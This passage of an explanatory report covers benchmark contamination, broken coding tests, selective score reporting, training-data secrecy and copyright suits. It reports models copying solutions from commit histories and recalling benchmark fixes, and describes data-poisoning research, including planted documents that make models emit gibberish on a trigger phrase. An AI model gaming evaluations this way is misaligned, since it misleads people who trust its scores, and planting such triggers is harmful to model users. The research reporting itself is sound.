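Meanwhile, developers had begun using SWE-bench Verified as a model for training data. The benchmark has no training split in the old sense, so they in effect built their own. SWE-rebench, the public project that turns pull requests into RL tasks, uses the same two kinds of tests as the benchmark and has produced more than 40 times as many tasks. DeepSeek also trained on coding tasks from GitHub.

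Practice on such tasks teaches a model to pass tests, which is only part of a programmer's job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR notes that the models got one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might solve many of these problems.

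In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular details of implementation
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention
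- 5.1% had other problems

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share still comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate. A model that failed these tasks but solved all the rest would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

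OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce from memory the human-written fix or details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the project added in a later version. This parameter was not specified in the task description, but the tests required it.

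### A replacement that lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The data vendor Scale built this test, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8.

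If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Cheating may also have raised some scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

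After SWE-bench Verified, developers looked for another public coding test. Devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post that draws on a podcast with OpenAI staff, reports that OpenAI's post-training teams had been pushing for a harder test. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that such tests mattered to the people who train the models as well as to those who advertise them.

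### Who could see FrontierMath

Benchmark developers can keep questions out of training data by not publishing them. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits an answer that a program can check.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the problem statements and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

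Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath. It received permission shortly before December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, as the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* soon complained. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician acknowledging that OpenAI had the dataset and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score.

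Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or by hiring mathematicians to write similar ones. Withholding 50 solutions prevents a company from copying those answers, but it doesn't prevent these other uses.

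In the online discussion *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), mathematicians disagreed about how much this mattered. Kevin Buzzard felt he had been tricked into making a public statement about the test's difficulty that made OpenAI's result sound more impressive. Jason Rute was less worried, because OpenAI and Google could also see public tests, and people had trusted them for years not to train on those. He expected the o3 result to more or less hold up.

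Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

That access may have helped o3 in 2024, but it has not kept OpenAI in the lead. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had solved about 88% of the hardest group of problems, roughly ten points more than the next model, according to Digital Applied (2026).

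### Chatbot Arena and its data

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, uses a test without fixed questions. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

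*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the month before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten over three months. A company could publish only the best version's result. Ratings depend partly on luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high even if all the versions are equally good.

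The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one of their own models, which got ratings of 1059 and 1097. Two identical copies of another model got 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error. Their simulations are less convincing because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's *Our response* objects that the spread of ratings in the simulation was arbitrary. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead would win 51.6% of the time.

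Arena also replied that any company may test privately and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought an earlier reply from Arena avoided the main complaint, that companies could pick their best score and hide the rest. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized to appeal to human voters, and in an April 2025 post Willison quoted Arena as saying Meta should have made that clearer.

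Arena also supplies training data, and some companies get much more of it than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer that connects its model to Arena through its own service sees every request the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample of those requests.

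Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena's site. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved its performance on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. Most of the research team also worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies the team criticized. Still, the experiment shows how a developer can raise a model's score by collecting data that resembles the test, without improving the model much on other tasks.

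### Which scores developers report

Developers now choose which benchmarks to mention, whereas competitors in the ImageNet contest all had to report the same metric. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers named in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

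The best-known tests were AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). AIME 2025 appeared in just under half of the announcements, and the tenth most common test appeared in about a quarter. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench called it a coding test, and others used labels such as "reasoning".

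Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use the benchmark scores in model announcements mainly to present an image of progress. With so many tests to choose from, almost any developer can find one on which its model does well. But their count gives an obscure test as much weight as a famous one, and it leaves out system cards, which often contain more results. About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge, so most developers still report some common scores, alongside many from tests that no other developer uses.

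Companies also write more of the tests. Of the people who wrote benchmarks from 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% at universities. Scale, Mercor and Snorkel sell training data and publish their own benchmarks. Mercor tested Claude Fable 5 before its release and reported in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) that the model led by 20 points. If a vendor's test becomes popular, developers have a reason to buy the kind of data the vendor sells.

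### What private tests cost

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, 18 months after FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. It has published only 12 of the remaining 338, so outsiders could not have found most of these errors. Errors can go unnoticed for a long time in public tests too, and OpenAI took about as long to find those in SWE-bench Verified. But anyone can check a public test, which is how independent researchers found thousands of wrong labels in ImageNet.

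Private test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so the more often a private test is used, the more companies have had a chance to see it. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the data, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

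Outsiders also need to know how the grading works. On Snorkel's Senior SWE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When the graders also considered good design, GPT-5.5 dropped to 15.9% and Fable 5 led with 29.1% (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). Without the grading rules, outsiders could not decide which ranking to believe.

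Tests a developer keeps in-house are even harder to check. Rute mentions that Google has two hidden mathematics benchmarks, and OpenAI wants to invest in more privately written tests.

Some benchmark designs avoid some of these drawbacks. In the mathematicians' discussion, Joseph Myers favored contests that use each problem once and never give it to the developers, although the organizers then have to keep writing new ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key to leak. This second approach works only where a program can recognize a correct solution, which is rarely possible for a legal brief or a business plan.

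### Common targets, separate training data

Benchmarks also influence data much earlier in training. Open projects choose their web filters by comparing scores on public tests, and the Allen Institute found that the best mixture of sources changed when it measured different tasks. The leading companies could be doing the same with private tests, but they do not publish their experiments.

SWE-bench probably helped determine which part of a programmer's job developers trained models to do first. The main alternative explanation is customer demand. Developers earn a lot from coding tools, so they would have collected coding tasks without the benchmark. But programmers also review other people's work, discuss designs and write documentation. Demand alone does not explain why so many of the collected tasks have SWE-bench's form, with a problem report, a snapshot of the code and two sets of tests.

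One could test this by comparing a model's gains on well-known benchmarks with its gains on new tests of the same skill. Larger gains on the well-known benchmarks would suggest that developers had prepared for them. METR found a similar pattern, with test scores rising 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval rate. However, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best models of their time.

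The evidence so far suggests that public benchmarks still serve as targets, though each one stops being useful within a year or two. They no longer supply the training data for the strongest models, whose developers use private data to pursue the same targets.

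## Why developers keep training data secret, and how far the reasons hold

Even if private data is what keeps the best models ahead, developers could tell the public more about it than they do. They and their defenders give several reasons for secrecy: rivals would copy costly work, copyright owners would sue, the data contains personal information, attackers could exploit it, and published test questions lose their value. How far each reason holds depends on what people want the developer to do:

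- **Release.** Anyone can download the corpus, as with Dolma 3.
- **Description.** The developer publishes the sources, amounts and processing steps, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-3.
- **Audit.** An outside examiner inspects the data under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Queries.** The developer keeps the data but answers questions about it, such as whether it includes a particular book.

### Costly work that rivals could copy

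OpenAI cited competition when it declined to disclose how it had built GPT-4's dataset. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the model's size private. xAI has since argued in court that its datasets are trade secrets.

This is a strong argument against releasing expert examples and graded tasks, because a rival could start training on them the same day. A description reveals much less. If a developer announced that it had 5,000 graded tasks in tax accounting, rivals would learn which skill it was working on, but they would still have to hire accountants to write their own tasks. The argument is weakest against describing user records, which nobody can reproduce from a summary.

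A detailed account of how a developer filters web pages would help rivals more, since anyone can apply the same filter to Common Crawl. Some of this knowledge already spreads through open projects and departing staff. Rivals have stayed within four to ten months of the leaders, which could mean either that secrecy achieves little or that they would be closer without it.

Companies sometimes cite commercial secrecy to cover other motives. In Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by authors over the training of Llama, Meta asked the court to seal parts of its internal discussions about pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business information that competitors could use.

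### How naming a source can lead to a lawsuit

That suit grew out of a disclosure in Meta's LLaMA paper of February 2023, which mentioned the Books3 collection. In July three authors sued, and their complaint traced the books from Meta's paper to the published description of The Pile, and from there to the file-sharing site Bibliotik. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a report that described its sources in a single phrase. Meta had probably finished most of that report before the authors sued, so the suit doesn't explain why Meta disclosed less. But it showed other developers that publishing a detailed table of training data could help someone sue them.

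US law makes the possible cost proportional to the number of works. A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the range is

482,000 × $750 = $361.5 million, to 482,000 × $150,000 = $72.3 billion

A list of titles could therefore show which works a developer owes damages for, unless it had permission or a legal defense. The usual defense is *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

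### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. William Alsup ruled on the main questions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He considered three things Anthropic had done with books and reached a separate decision on each:

| What Anthropic did | Decision |
|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Fair use |
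| Bought and scanned print books | Fair use |
| Downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a library | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work, and he noted that the case would be different if they had. He allowed the scanning because each digital copy replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company.

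The pirated copies came from three collections. In early 2021, Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic argued that it needed the copies for training. Alsup answered that it had built a permanent library, which included books it had decided never to train on, and that it could have paid for the copies.

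Secrecy hurt Anthropic's case at this point. The company resisted showing which copies it had trained on. It had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the data mixes for various models, but took it back in April 2025. A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it, so Alsup held the gaps in the record against Anthropic.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). They will receive about $3,000 per book. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the sum was too small, and describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright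 case. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than two and a half weeks, on average.

The settlement's administrators put a list of the books online so that authors can search for a title and see whether the settlement covers it. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not which ones it trained on.

### The rulings since then

Two days after Alsup's order, Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training in Kadrey v. Meta, but for different reasons. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* compares the two decisions. Chhabria did not accept that downloading pirated books defeated Meta's defense. But unlike Alsup, he thought authors could suffer legally relevant harm from competing AI-written books that copy nothing from theirs. The authors suing Meta lost because they had not shown such harm. Their claim that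 Meta had also distributed books to others while downloading them remained open, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions taken from Westlaw's short summaries of court opinions. The court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of these summaries. The two products had the same purpose. The court also wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," since ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions.

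ROSS's system only retrieved existing text, and the judges stressed that they were not ruling on generative AI. Lawyers still expect parties in other AI suits to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ROSS also did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, which matters to developers who buy expert-written data from vendors and may not know what the experts copied.

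Anthropic faces a similar argument about necessity from Universal, Concord and ABKCO, which are suing over the lyrics to 499 songs. The company acknowledges that it trained Claude on the lyrics, along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also says it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers reply that if Anthropic did not need them, it had no excuse for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Alsup had rejected much the same argument about books, reasoning that a model needs so much text that using any one book is about as reasonable as using another.

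Judge Eumi Lee has not yet ruled on the lyrics. At a hearing on October 21, she seemed open to Anthropic's defense (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about Claude's outputs (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

The largest American case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Damages of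 $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because some works may not be registered and a court may count many articles as one work.

A Munich court ruled against OpenAI after prompts led its model to reproduce song lyrics, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). The court did not need a list of the training data because the outputs showed that the lyrics were in the model.

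### What the rulings do to the incentive to disclose

Under Alsup's approach, a developer can disclose at little risk that it bought its books, but one that downloaded them from a pirate site has a strong reason not to disclose it. If other courts follow him, copyright will become a weaker reason for secrecy as developers replace pirated copies with bought or licensed ones.

Chhabria's approach leaves developers at some legal risk even for books they bought. If a developer revealed that it had trained on 50,000 romance novels, romance writers could cite that number to argue that its model floods their market. After ROSS, a developer might also hesitate to name reference works that compete with its own products.

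Developers' fear of lawsuits explains their secrecy better than it justifies it. If a claim is valid, the developer is hiding evidence from the people it owes money. The developer has a fairer complaint when the claim is weak, because lawsuits can be long and expensive even for a defendant that wins. The suits against OpenAI have already lasted three years and are expensive to defend.

Copyright is a much better reason not to release the corpus. Alsup relied partly on the fact that nobody outside Anthropic received the scanned books. A company that posted them online would be distributing copies, and a ruling that training is fair use would not protect it. LAION, a German nonprofit, partly avoids this problem by publishing captions and links to images instead of the images themselves. A Hamburg appeals court found that LAION's dataset fell within a copyright exception for text and data mining.

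### Personal data, sabotage and dangerous knowledge

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations, and publishing them could expose its users even with the names removed, as the Netflix contest showed. Web pages also contain personal information, and collecting it in one searchable place can do harm even if each page was already public. These are good reasons not to release the data, but they don't justify hiding how many conversations a developer uses or how it removes names from them.

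Some developers also worry that attackers would use a public corpus to plan *data poisoning*, the planting of text or images in training data to make a model misbehave. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that many links in public image datasets pointed to expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in one dataset. Poisoning a language model may take very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters, which made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

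The expired-domain attack affects people who later download files from the dataset's links, not a developer that already has its own copy. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a fingerprint of each file so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Attackers don't need a published list of sources to guess that developers train on Wikipedia and GitHub. A working copy of the quality filter would help them more than the list, because they could rewrite a planted page until it passed.

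Developers remove some text from their training data, such as detailed material on biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained without such text resisted attempts to teach it to them with up to 300 million tokens of further training. Publishing the removed text would give anyone trying to restore the knowledge a ready-made training set.

Releasing only the filtered corpus is less dangerous. Someone could compare it with Common Crawl to see which pages are missing, but the pages removed as dangerous would be mixed in with an enormous amount of spam and duplicates.

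### Test questions

The risk of contamination is a good reason to keep FrontierMath's problems private, but it doesn't apply to the rest of a training corpus. A developer can also check its corpus for overlap with a private test without either side revealing its text. The test's owner could convert every run of 13 words into a fingerprint and send the developer only the fingerprints. The developer would do the same with its corpus and report the matches. This method would miss paraphrased and translated questions.

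### Which reasons rule out which kind of disclosure

The table rates how strongly each reason counts against each kind of disclosure.

| Reason | Release | Description | Audit | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals could copy the work | Strong | Moderate for filtering methods, weak for user records | Weak | Weak if limited |
| Copyright | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personal data | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak if limited |
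| Poisoning | Moderate | Weak, unless it includes the filter | Weak | Weak |
| Dangerous knowledge | Strong for removed pages | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Test questions | Strong for the questions | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Queries need limits because a rival could use them to work out the mixture. If it asked about n random pages from a site and the developer had used a share p of them, the standard error of its estimate would be

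√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10,000 pages, this is at most half a percentage point. A developer could prevent such sampling by answering only people who prove that they own the work or that the personal data is theirs.

Audits are the hardest form of disclosure for developers to reject, because an auditor can examine all the data without publishing it. OpenAI has already allowed a similar inspection under court supervision, in which lawyers and experts for The New York Times and the Daily News searched its training data on computers that OpenAI provided. By November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours on the search, and OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results, apparently by accident. Such inspections are slow, and a developer that fears copyright claims would still worry about what an auditor might report.

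### Why IBM can disclose more

IBM shows that a large company can describe its training data and stay in business. Stanford researchers gave IBM 95 out of 100 in their 2025 transparency index and found that outsiders could rebuild its training data from its disclosures. IBM also gives auditors access to the data.

But IBM has less to lose by disclosing its training data than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Its Granite models are mostly small, anyone can download them, and they do not compete with the strongest models. IBM earns its money from software and services for businesses, and a clear account of its data helps it sell to the many customers who want to know that a model will not get them sued. It also promises to cover copyright claims against its own models.

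OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses that worry about lawsuits, so they could gain some of the same trust. They would give up more, because their models' lead may depend on data that rivals want to imitate. That is a reason to withhold filters and graded tasks, but a much weaker reason to withhold token counts for broad categories such as books, code and user conversations.

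## What closed data costs research and outside checking

Closed training data limits what people outside the companies can study and check, even where developers have good reasons for keeping it private. Researchers who can't search the data often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer, and nobody outside can look for material that should not be there. The effect on research varies a good deal, because researchers can answer many questions with only a model's weights, or just its outputs.

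### Searching for test questions

Checking a public corpus for contamination mostly means searching it for test questions. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models for questions from the MMLU exam. They found 24% of the questions word for word in OLMo 2's data, compared with 1% in the first OLMo's. One source was an educational website that had posted much of the electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations.

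Finding a test question in a model's training data does not show that it raised the model's score. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions with matches than on the others, but for Llama 3.1 8B the gap on the same questions was 8.4 points. Other developers may have crawled the same websites, or the matching questions may be easier. Some matches were phrases that could come from any exam, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" To measure the effect properly, someone would have to retrain the model without those pages.

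Without the corpus, researchers have to rely on indirect signs:

- **Completion.** They cut a question short and see whether the model supplies the rest. OpenAI used similar evidence when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.
- **Newer tests.** They compare a model's score on an old test with its score on a similar one written after the model's release. A drop suggests contamination, unless the new test is harder.
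- **Order.** Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order. A model that never saw the file should find that order no more probable than a random one. In 2023 Yonatan Oren and colleagues at Stanford used this to detect contamination in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using test sets of only 1,000 examples.

The order test needs the probability that the model assigns to a whole text, which closed services rarely supply. It also fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

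### Training on the test deliberately

Godey and colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, built Gaperon, a fully open family of French and English models. They continued training some versions on a data mix that included the test splits of common benchmarks, to see what cheating would achieve.

| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, trained on tests | All tests, clean | All tests, trained on tests |
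|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 52.0 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| Gaperon 24B | 52.2 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 81.1 |

The smaller model gained surprisingly little, even though it had seen the answers many times. It matched Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on average only once test data made up 16% of the mix. The team thinks the rest of the mix kept the model from memorizing everything. The quality of its ordinary writing fell somewhat, according to a language model acting as judge.

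A new test would not necessarily have exposed the cheating, because training on leaked exams apparently raised scores on other exams too. The 8B model's score on CareQA, a healthcare exam that the team had left out of the training mix, rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3.

Contamination on this scale is unlikely to happen by accident, but ordinary data cleaning can make smaller leaks worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 web pages and had four quality classifiers rank the whole collection. The DCLM classifier, which favors explanations, put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would raise the leaked questions' share of the data about 20-fold, so the model would see each one far more often in a training run of fixed length.

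The experiment used only 35 questions. Still, the rise from 1% to 24% fits the fact that the Allen Institute used DCLM data for OLMo 2 but not for the first OLMo. Gaperon's own classifier, which rates general writing quality, did not favor test questions much, but the clean Gaperon models also scored poorly on benchmarks.

Godey and colleagues admit that they chose not to remove test questions from their training data, because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers might have left them in. Developers of closed models have the same incentive, and outsiders cannot search those models' training data for test questions.

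### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Undisclosed data can also leave researchers unsure what an experiment has found. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points, but they often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

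Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, usually a fraction ε of its old value. Random rewards raise and lower a probability equally often, so the changes cancel out on average while the probability stays within the allowed range. Once it leaves that range, GRPO tends to push it back. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the correction works equally in both directions. A token at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the correction never pushes this token down, and it tends to become even more likely.

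On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its mathematics solutions as code without running it, and these solutions are more often correct. Their share rose from 65% to more than 90% during training with spurious rewards.

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model was mostly retrieving memorized answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

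| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. The model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text. These numbers are hard to explain unless the problems were in its training data.

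The evidence that memorization caused the gains is weaker. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate long arithmetic problems that no corpus could contain, and trained Qwen on 700 of them at a time. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed no reliable gain with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. The team concluded that this ruled out Qwen's general mathematical ability as the explanation. But long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in many ways, and the team had to use a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers.

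*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. This argument requires training problems that the model had not already seen. The researchers did not find their datasets among the sources Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and wrote that they "believe" there was no overlap. But the model could still have seen copies of the problems on ordinary web pages, which a list of sources would not reveal.

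Some of the improvement may not have come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, so part of the gain only restored what the model could already do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies.

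In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They chose OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute has published saved versions of the model from throughout its training. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average for a version from the end of pretraining, and 26.8 points for one with just 5 billion more tokens of mid-training. The model could not have memorized new problems, so leaked test questions cannot be the whole explanation.

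They also trained both versions on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward doesn't fully explain the difference either. But the effect is erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain, and across twelve mid-training versions the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

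*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. If Alibaba published its corpus, researchers could quickly search it for MATH-500 and count the copies. Finding out whether those copies caused the gains would take another training run without them. Researchers could try something similar with OLMo 2 by repeating its mid-training without some of the data.

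The dispute matters for the many other studies of reinforcement learning that relied on Qwen2.5 and the same benchmarks. Researchers can avoid much of the trouble without Alibaba's help by using problems newer than the model and testing more than one model family. *Spurious Rewards* also recommends random rewards as a routine control.

### Which conclusions need which access

Plenty of research does not need the training data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out which conclusions each kind of access can support:

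| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behavior from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

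Three problems limit outside checks of closed models. The company can change or withdraw the model. The product may include hidden instructions, web search or other software, so a good answer may not be due to the language model itself. Users usually see only the text, not the probabilities the model used to generate it.

Mathematicians can check an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture without knowing anything about the model or its data.

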